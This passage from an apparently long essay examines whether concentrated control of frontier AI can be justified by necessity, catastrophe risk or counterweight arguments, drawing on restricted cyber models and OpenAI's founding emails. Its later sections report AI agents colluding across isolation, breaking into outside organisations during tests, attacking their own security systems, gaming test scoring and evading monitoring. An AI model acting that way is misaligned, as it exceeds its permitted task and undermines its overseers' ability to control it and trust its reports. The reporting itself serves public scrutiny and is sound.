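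### Necessity in international law

Holders sometimes claim that their power is necessary, which is a stronger claim than that it is the best arrangement available. Governments have often claimed necessity, so international lawyers have had to work out what such a claim requires. In 1914, for example, Germany cited necessity to excuse its occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg.

The modern rule on necessity is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state that pleads necessity for breaking an international obligation must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must also show that the act did not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community.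 A state cannot plead necessity at all if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation itself rules out the plea.

A state's plea of necessity is a helpful analogy for many defences of concentrated control because it has the same structure. In both cases, somebody has a good complaint and is told that a disaster would otherwise have followed. The analogy is imperfect, since AI companies are not states and a chief executive can control a model without breaking any obligation.

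Under the "only way" requirement, a state that has another lawful option must take it, even if it costs more or is less convenient, and cooperation with other states counts as an option. In 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. The British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It said it had first tried everything else, and no other state protested.

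In the invented example, the single company could not make a comparable claim to be necessary, even if there were no risk of abuse. A consortium would reduce the risk from 12% to 5%, so sole control is not the only way to avoid most of the danger. Without abuse, the company would reduce the risk to 4%, so it could still be the best arrangement by one percentage point. To call it necessary, the people who control it would have to explain why a 5% risk is intolerable and a 4% risk is not.

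The peril must also be real and imminent; a state's fear that something might happen isn't enough. A distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain to arrive, and some scientific uncertainty is acceptable when the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the danger. The worst AI catastrophes would be grave, but whether the evidence shows them to be imminent in this sense is much more contentious.

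A dispute over the Danube shows how the conditions work together. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams. Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, arguing that the project endangered the environment. In 1997, the International Court of Justice accepted that necessity can excuse a breach of international law, but rejected Hungary's plea. The court was not convinced that Hungary had no other way to deal with the danger. It also held that Hungary was not the sole judge of whether the conditions were met, and that Hungary had helped bring about the situation. Hungary had agreed to speed up the work early in 1989, only months before suspending it.

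### Emergencies that the holders helped to cause

A developer that says it must stay ahead because others are racing, whatever their reasons, may be in Hungary's position. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a competing chatbot about ten weeks later. A company that releases its systems early and raises money by promising to be first gives its rivals reason to hurry. If it then cites their hurry to justify its own power, it relies on a danger it helped create.

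Its holders may answer that the race would have happened anyway. This may be true, but every other leading company can say the same. If the answer excused each of them, nobody would be responsible for a race they all joined. Article 25 avoids this result because it is enough that a state *contributed* to the situation, though the contribution must be substantial. A leading company that set the pace would presumably meet that standard, while a small company that joined late might not.

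Kolodny's comparison concerns which arrangement would serve everyone best from now on, so a company with a bad history can still be the safest one to leave in charge. Its history alone does not require it to give up its systems immediately. Similarly, if an arsonist has the only hose in the street, it would be wrong to punish him by taking it away if his innocent neighbours would lose their houses as a result.

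But the arsonist cannot use the fire to dismiss complaints about him, and he should hand over the hose if a firefighter arrives. An impersonal justification supports an office, not a particular occupant, so if a holder helped to start a race, that counts in favour of replacing her if someone else can do the job. She should also consider whether she could help to end the race instead of winning it, because a truce among the leading companies depends partly on her. And she may owe something to the people who are made worse off. When a plea of necessity succeeds in international law, the state may still have to pay compensation, and its original duty revives as soon as the danger has passed. When Hungary pleaded necessity, it accepted that it would have to compensate its partner.

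Excluding everyone who contributed may seem too harsh when lives are at stake. The law has a gentler rule for what it calls distress, as when a captain brings a ship into foreign waters without permission to save the people on board. A captain who contributed to the trouble can still plead distress, unless the trouble was due to his own conduct, alone or together with other causes. Holders might prefer this comparison because they also say they are saving lives, but distress covers only the captain's own life and the lives of people in his care. A developer has not been put in charge of humanity, and by claiming the captain's plea she would be assuming the authority in dispute.

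There is also reason to be strict about self-created emergencies, because people would have an incentive to create danger if managing it well could give them a lasting right to power.

### One Western project or several

Some plans for governing AI would create a single national or allied project by merging the leading Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares this with having several projects. It provides much of the material needed for Kolodny's comparison, though it does not discuss him.

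One safety argument for a single project is that it would have no Western competitors to race against. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other and governments could use regulation to slow down several projects. Competition can also improve safety when companies scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

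The effect on competition with China is also uncertain. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead and so have time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and pausing would be politically hard for an American project set up to beat China. A large project might also become bureaucratic and lose its lead.

Security is the other main safety argument. A single project would give thieves fewer systems to attack, and the government could protect it well, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought suspects that merging would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to keep trying.

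However, a sole project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less access to them. Fewer independent experts could expose wrongdoing, such as someone training the AI to be secretly loyal to particular people. The project would also be closer to the government, and Forethought thinks these factors together would make a coup more likely. A well-designed project could have internal checks, but they would depend on policies that its leaders might later drop, whereas competition limits each project even if its leaders object.

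Forethought's best guess is that merging would be bad overall because of these risks. It stresses that it is very unsure, but it also says that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

For Kolodny, that uncertainty already counts against a sole project in private or national hands. If several regulated projects are a less unequal arrangement, the sole project has to be strictly safer, and Forethought cannot tell whether it would be safer at all. But this conclusion depends on Forethought's estimates. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, and admits that many people put it higher. Someone with a higher estimate might argue that each additional project is another chance to build such a system, or that one slow, bureaucratic project is what we need. If the higher estimate were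 right, the sole project could meet Kolodny's requirement.

Supporters of a merger sometimes avoid the comparison by saying that the merger will happen anyway, which implies that there are no available alternatives. Forethought disagrees. Very expensive training runs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If total revenue from AGI is R, each project spends C on training, and the projects share the revenue equally, the market can support up to R/C projects, so two can survive if revenue is at least twice the training cost of one. A leading company might still pull far ahead by using AI to improve its own AI. Forethought suggests that governments could limit such a lead, for example by making the company sell cheap access to systems nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Governments could also get involved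 through defence contracts without merging the projects.

Forethought thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several. So a defender of the sole project has to show that it is better than intermediate designs too. In one such design, a central body only trains and tests the basic model and must share it with many companies, which adapt and sell it. In another, there are several projects, but each needs a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Likewise, the companies that now lead cannot defend themselves by showing that a badly designed merger would be worse.

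More recently, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examined another candidate, in which governments would develop AGI together. *An international project to develop AGI*, part of the series, includes a draft treaty in plain English, and its author tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable. The series is unfinished, and Forethought does not plan to continue this line of research, so it is better evidence that the alternative deserves attention than that it would succeed. In an interview about the series, Rose Hadshar of Forethought discusses a model based on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and other governments founded in 1964. Under this model, AGI would be commercial infrastructure, and members would share control through voting rules.

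An international project of this kind could be the only one in the world and still give more people a say than three companies with fifteen holders between them, so the number of projects is a poor measure of inequality. The treaty would determine how many more people had a say. A coalition led by the United States might give its smaller members little influence, and people in countries outside it would have none.

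## Keeping dangerous AI in few hands to prevent catastrophe

Companies decide who may use frontier AI's most dangerous abilities, because no consortium of governments controls it yet. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a few testers. Both companies said they were keeping dangerous tools away from attackers.

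These decisions apply the catastrophe argument, which holds that frontier AI should stay in few hands because wider control would make a disaster more likely. A complete version of it needs four premises:

1. Some AI systems can cause a disaster.
2. A disaster becomes more likely as more people control such systems.
3. No less unequal arrangement would control the danger as well.
4. The people who control the systems now are careful enough.

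Someone can agree that AI is dangerous and that wide control would make it more dangerous, but still reject the conclusion because the few people in charge are reckless or a public body would do just as well.

### What the systems can do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But a company benefits from making its products sound powerful, so outside tests are better evidence.

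*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

The second kind simulates a whole attack. AISI built a corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look around to full control, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished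 Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones. AISI gave the model network access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

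OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, and *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack.

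An outside test partly supports OpenAI's rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest tier.

There is good evidence that these systems could do serious damage, but much less that they could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the software of most of the organisations it works with could affect more than 100 million people, but "affect" covers both someone who can't use her bank account for a day and someone who dies because a hospital loses power. Skilled hackers could also do some of this damage without AI. A justification for restricting a model has to rest on the harm the model would add, and none of these tests measures that.

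### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) give the best-known explanation of why more holders would mean more risk even if most of them are decent and sensible. They consider a group of people who care only about the common good, each of whom could do something that would significantly affect all the others. They show that if each person acts on her own judgement, somebody will go ahead more often than is best.

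This happens because people make mistakes in both directions, but only one person has to act. Suppose 50 companies have the same model, and each sincerely asks whether publishing its weights would do more good than harm. If publication would be a disaster and 49 of them see this, the last one can still publish. The most optimistic company therefore decides for everyone, and it has probably underestimated the danger. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less.

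A simple formula shows how quickly the risk can grow. Let *q* be the probability that any one holder causes a disaster over some period, and let *n* be the number of holders. If the holders are independent, the probability that none of them causes a disaster is (1−*q*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

When *q* is 5%, the total is about 23% for five holders and 92% for fifty.

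Holders fail independently if one's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. AI companies are not independent, because they hire from the same pool of people and use similar methods. If five companies each had a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be between 5% and 25%. It would be 5% if they relied on the same faulty safety technique and always failed together, and 25% if their failures never coincided.

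The number of holders also matters less than the formula might suggest. Two holders who each have a 12% chance of causing a disaster pose about the same total risk, 23%, as five who each have a 5% chance. Shutting down three careful companies would achieve nothing if it made the remaining two careless. *q* can also depend on *n*, because competitors may hurry each other or catch each other's mistakes.

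Bostrom and colleagues do not conclude that fewer people should have the ability to act. In the published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), they propose a principle that discourages people from acting alone. The holders could follow it by voting. Suppose that five holders each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly supporting a disastrous release, and that a release needs three votes. The chance that at least three of them make the mistake is

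10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

A sole holder with the same judgement would make the mistake 5% of the time. So the curse is a reason to stop people from acting alone, and a sole holder always acts alone. It supports sharing decisions at least as well as it supports having few holders.

Voting works only if nobody can ignore the result, and it does nothing about theft or accidents, which become more likely with every company that stores a copy of the weights. If a release required unanimity, the most pessimistic holder could block one that would do a lot of good.

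*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people able to act alone can avoid the curse if they know about it and allow for it, much as an experienced bidder lowers her bid. But the adjustment would have to be large. To keep the total risk at 5%, each of five independent holders would need to reduce her own risk to about 1%, and each of fifty to about 0.1%. The overconfident holders, who cause the problem, are also the least likely to adjust.

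Another essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who act without everyone's consent usually do good. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. That is a fair reason not to apply the principle to every invention or act of protest, but it is weaker evidence about publishing a dangerous model, because people would have survived if most of the initiatives in that record had gone wrong.

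### Who may use the restricted models

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because other developers would soon have similar models, and some might not be committed to using them safely. It wanted the maintainers of important software to find and fix flaws in that software first. This reason is impersonal because it would apply equally if a competitor had built the model. The independent developer Willison (2026) accepted it on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

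Anthropic initially gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

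In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This brought the total to about 200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

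Later that month, Anthropic introduced a less restrictive arrangement. It put the same kind of model on general sale as Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and kept the Mythos version for vetted organisations. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the terms for a later model, which costs $8 and $40 per million tokens. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

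OpenAI also limited access to the model's most dangerous uses. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release of Astra on 3 September, with extra protections against hacking. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters are supposed to catch some of the rest. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend this to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

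This kind of access is valuable, and the companies also sell it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that can use Mythos has an advantage over a competitor that can't. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue. The choice of recipients therefore needs its own justification, although this commercial interest does not make the safety reason false.

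### The case for wider access

Anthropic itself has provided some of the best evidence that too few people have these tools. When it extended access to about 200 organisations in June, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if only 200,000 needed them, Anthropic had given access to about one in a thousand.

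The others still get some protection. When the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in Linux, every hospital that runs Linux becomes safer once it installs the update. But this doesn't help with software that a hospital wrote for itself or bought from a small supplier, and an attacker with a similar model could search that software for flaws too.

However, more access would not automatically mean more repairs. An initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and they had fixed 75. It was still early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. After finding a flaw, defenders, unlike attackers,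 still have to repair it and get people to install the repair.

Organisations that maintain their own code did better. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests giving priority to people who can fix the flaws they find, and paying for repairs where nobody else will. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic moved in that direction by announcing $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers.

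Adding holders can reduce the total risk if the new holders are defenders who make everyone safer. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. They share their models with five security teams, each of which has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The teams' repairs lower each company's risk from 5% to 3%. The chance of at least one disaster is now 1 − 0.97⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about 18%, even though there are twice as many holders. The second premise therefore needs evidence about *who* the additional holders would be.

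Publishing the weights would widen access much further. A university could study a model's faults without the developer's permission, and a hospital could run the model on its own machines without the risk of losing access. But attackers could remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. This favours caution, because a company that has been too strict can still admit more defenders later. Delay also does harm, though, since criminals can attack a hospital before it gets access.

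### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model protects people only while attackers have nothing equally good. Other companies began closing the gap with Mythos Preview almost at once. Within about a month of Anthropic's announcement, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a publicly available model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview in 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

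Anthropic could therefore limit access to its own model, but it could not keep the ability scarce. It could reply that OpenAI's safeguards still restricted attackers' use of GPT-5.5, and that a test of what a model can do does not measure how much help a criminal can get from it. Both points are true, but they also suggest that a public release with safeguards might have been a reasonable alternative to withholding the model. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos, but by June it was confident enough to release Fable.

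Users can remove such safeguards from open-weight models. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. If these lags also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between September 2026 and February 2027. But AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jump in ability. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

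So a justification for withholding a particular model may stop applying within a year, because withholding it protects nobody once anyone can download an equally capable one. But by then its developer will probably have built a better model and can make the same argument again. A series of temporary restrictions, each reasonable, could keep the same people in control indefinitely. This may still be justified if every new model really is more dangerous, but the evidence about Mythos Preview does not show that its successors will be.

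A short lag also makes it urgent to use the time well. If attackers will have the tools by February, defenders who get them in March gain nothing from the delay.

### Who could choose the users

Even if Anthropic was right that only about 200 organisations should have had Mythos in June, that does not mean its leaders should have chosen them. The company could have kept the weights on its own servers while an independent body decided who could use the model. This would have created no extra copies to steal, and each organisation would still have had to pass the same security checks.

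Anthropic has practically conceded that such an arrangement would be desirable. When it announced Project Glasswing, it wrote that "an independent, third-party body" bringing together companies and the public sector might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term. Its leaders' power to choose fails Kolodny's comparison as soon as such a body could do the job equally well. Nobody had set one up in April, and a few months' delay would have used up much of the defenders' head start. That is a good defence of what Anthropic did in April, but it weakens with every month in which the company could have helped create one.

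A government can also take over the decision. After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the United States used its export-control rules to order the company to suspend all access to both. When the government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations. Americans can vote for their government, but a hospital in Kenya has no more say over American officials than over Anthropic's directors, so transferring the decision to those officials does little to reduce the inequality for its staff.

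### The holders' own failures

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the research non-profit METR (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

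Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models was Mythos 5, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. A malicious program that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

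None of this was a catastrophe, but it affects the argument because it shows that restrictions on customers don't limit what a model does in its developer's own tests. It also shows that the number of holders is a poor guide to the number of things that can go wrong, since a single holder was running 1,200 agents at once. A company that restricts access to its models while running more and more copies of them may increase its *q* even as it keeps *n* small.

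OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack, but it was not using them in the test. It has since tightened its controls and paused some training while it did so. It also built a simulation to check whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

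On 28 September, AISI published a less reassuring result. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. OpenAI and AISI used different simulations, so both results may be correct. AISI also counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. But anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was much safer than its predecessor in this respect.

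OpenAI does publish some bad news about itself. In its safety overview for Astra, it acknowledges that the model sometimes evaded the company's monitoring when testers instructed it to, and that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Publishing this counts in favour of OpenAI's honesty, but the results are a reason not to rely on the company's monitoring alone.

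Public bodies make similar mistakes. OpenAI describes an AISI evaluation in which agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but AISI had given them live internet access and disabled the cyber filters on OpenAI's model. AISI later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond their task. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. So the companies' failures do not show that a public consortium would be more careful. Nobody has published how many tests each organisation ran, so their failure rates cannot be compared.

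The incidents are also a poor argument for publishing weights, because most new holders would have fewer security staff than OpenAI or Anthropic and could make the same mistakes. The incidents better support placing outside inspectors at the companies, with the power to stop a running test. Inspectors would not need copies of the weights, so they would add little to the risk of theft. Similarly, AISI is adding real-time monitoring to its own tests that can stop an agent when it goes beyond its task, according to SecurityBrief UK.

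## Holding power so that someone worse does not

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. By December the two men and a group of researchers had founded OpenAI. Their correspondence appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation of messages made public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog posts.

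Altman's email is an early version of the counterweight argument, that some people should hold great power over AI because otherwise worse people would. In full, the argument runs:

1. Somebody will hold this power whatever we do.
2. The likely alternative holder is worse than we are, by a standard that does not favour us.
3. If we hold the power, that person will not have it, or at least will not have it alone.
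4. No less unequal arrangement would achieve this.

An argument of this form can succeed. Suppose a village depends on one bridge, and the owner is about to sell it to a man who turns away anybody he has quarrelled with. A neighbour buys it first. She now has power over everyone who needs to cross, but she can justify this without mentioning her own interests. Her reason is that nobody should have to stay on good terms with that man to get home, and it would be just as good a reason if someone else had bought the bridge. Kolodny counts protecting people from inferiority as an impersonal reason, so hers is of the right kind. It suits his theory better than an appeal to catastrophe does, because she claims that her purchase reduces the hierarchy people live under, while a holder who appeals to catastrophe asks them to accept a hierarchy for the sake of their safety.

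Whether she is right depends on how she runs the bridge. If she may also turn away anyone she chooses, but is nicer about it, the villagers are better off but still depend on one person's goodwill. She does more for them if she charges everyone the same toll and lets the village council overrule her. If the council could have bought the bridge itself, she should have let it. Since Kolodny compares offices, a "worse" holder has to mean one whose office has fewer limits and more discretion, not just one with a worse character.

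### OpenAI as a check on Google

Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Musk says he broke with Larry Page, one of Google's founders, after Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over future digital life. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". If Musk described these attitudes accurately, anyone would have reason to worry about them.

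OpenAI's founders first planned to check Google by spreading AI widely. A draft of their announcement opposed concentrating it "in the hands of the few". Greg Brockman, a co-founder, later explained that many agents of roughly equal ability could restrain any single bad actor. Spreading AI this way would distribute power less unequally than creating a second powerful laboratory, so it would have met the argument's last premise rather well.

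Their plans for running the organisation were less egalitarian. In June 2015, Altman had proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Musk, Bill Gates, two other technology billionaires and Altman would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed. The plan to publish everything did not last. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use their work to build something unsafe. He added that openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime. The founders used the counterweight argument to set up a new laboratory and the catastrophe argument to keep its work private. The two arguments are compatible, but together they supported adding another closed laboratory to Google's.

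In 2017 the founders concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money to keep up. Musk wanted between 50 and 60% of the shares in a new company. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but during the negotiations he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but they thought it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, "especially given that we can create some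 other structure that avoids this possibility".

This is very close to Kolodny's comparison. Sutskever and Brockman accepted that AI was coming and that DeepMind was dangerous, but denied that Musk's control was the least unequal way of dealing with the danger. They could object on the grounds that he might change his mind and that a different company would do the same job, without thinking him worse than Hassabis or even bad.

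In the same email, they also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had kept them from raising the question of control sooner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says that the talks ended because the company refused to give him full control, and that the company also rejected his offer to merge it into Tesla.

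Musk left the board in February 2018. That month he had written that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without drastic changes at 0%, "not 1%", and added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone else, whose name is blacked out in the published version. Tech Emails, an archive of documents from the lawsuit, gives the name as Demis.

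Musk was wrong, and OpenAI became a serious rival to Google. Had he been right, OpenAI's leaders could not have used the counterweight argument, because a laboratory too weak to compete does not restrain anyone and might even help its rival. Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, had warned that such a laboratory would be helping Google for free if it kept publishing its research. Even with OpenAI as a rival, Google still builds frontier models, so OpenAI's leaders can claim at most that they kept Google from holding this power alone. That has some value, since a customer whom Google refuses can go elsewhere, but it is much less than keeping the power out of dangerous hands.

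### What the trial settled

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit's control that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their investment. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he and his colleagues had seen no alternative, given how much capital they needed. They had looked for other sources of money. The emails mention donations, joining Tesla and a cryptocurrency sale, which they dropped after their own safety staff raised concerns. They put less effort into finding other ways to share control. Most of the options they discussed moved power between Musk, Altman, their colleagues and their investors.

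Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of having "stolen a charity". He wanted the court to remove both men and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers said Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google, and had left when he could not control it. The evidence included texts in which he and Mark Zuckerberg discussed possibly buying OpenAI together.

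On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict form shows that the jury did not rule on the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

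The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI abandoned its mission, or whether it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as the company claimed. That claim used the counterweight argument to justify the laboratory's profits as well as its existence. The trial was more useful for the documents it made public. Each side's best evidence was that the other had wanted control, and both may have been right. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concludes that the trial exposed the flaws and "outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires steering AI.

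### A safety-focused company at the frontier

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that they did so because they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they were not confident that this would go well. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes the company as "a calculated bet" and argues that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

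Any developer could focus on safety, so that standard doesn't favour Anthropic as such. It is harder to see how Anthropic's presence restrains anybody. The company cannot stop its rivals from building what they like, and its models give them one more competitor to beat. It can only influence them indirectly, by publishing safety research on the most capable models, telling governments what such models can do, or setting an example that others feel they have to follow. This sometimes works. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safety measures, and within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks.

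How close to the frontier the company has to be is a separate question. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models and not push the frontier. They later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that, by the company's own description, did push it. Impressions given in private conversations are hard to check. But the difference between leading and following closely matters, because a company can do a lot of safety research on models slightly behind the best, and doing so puts less pressure on its rivals. To justify leading, Anthropic's leaders need a further claim, for instance that governments and competitors listen only to the leading company.

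In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised that if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, it would pause training until the measures caught up. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

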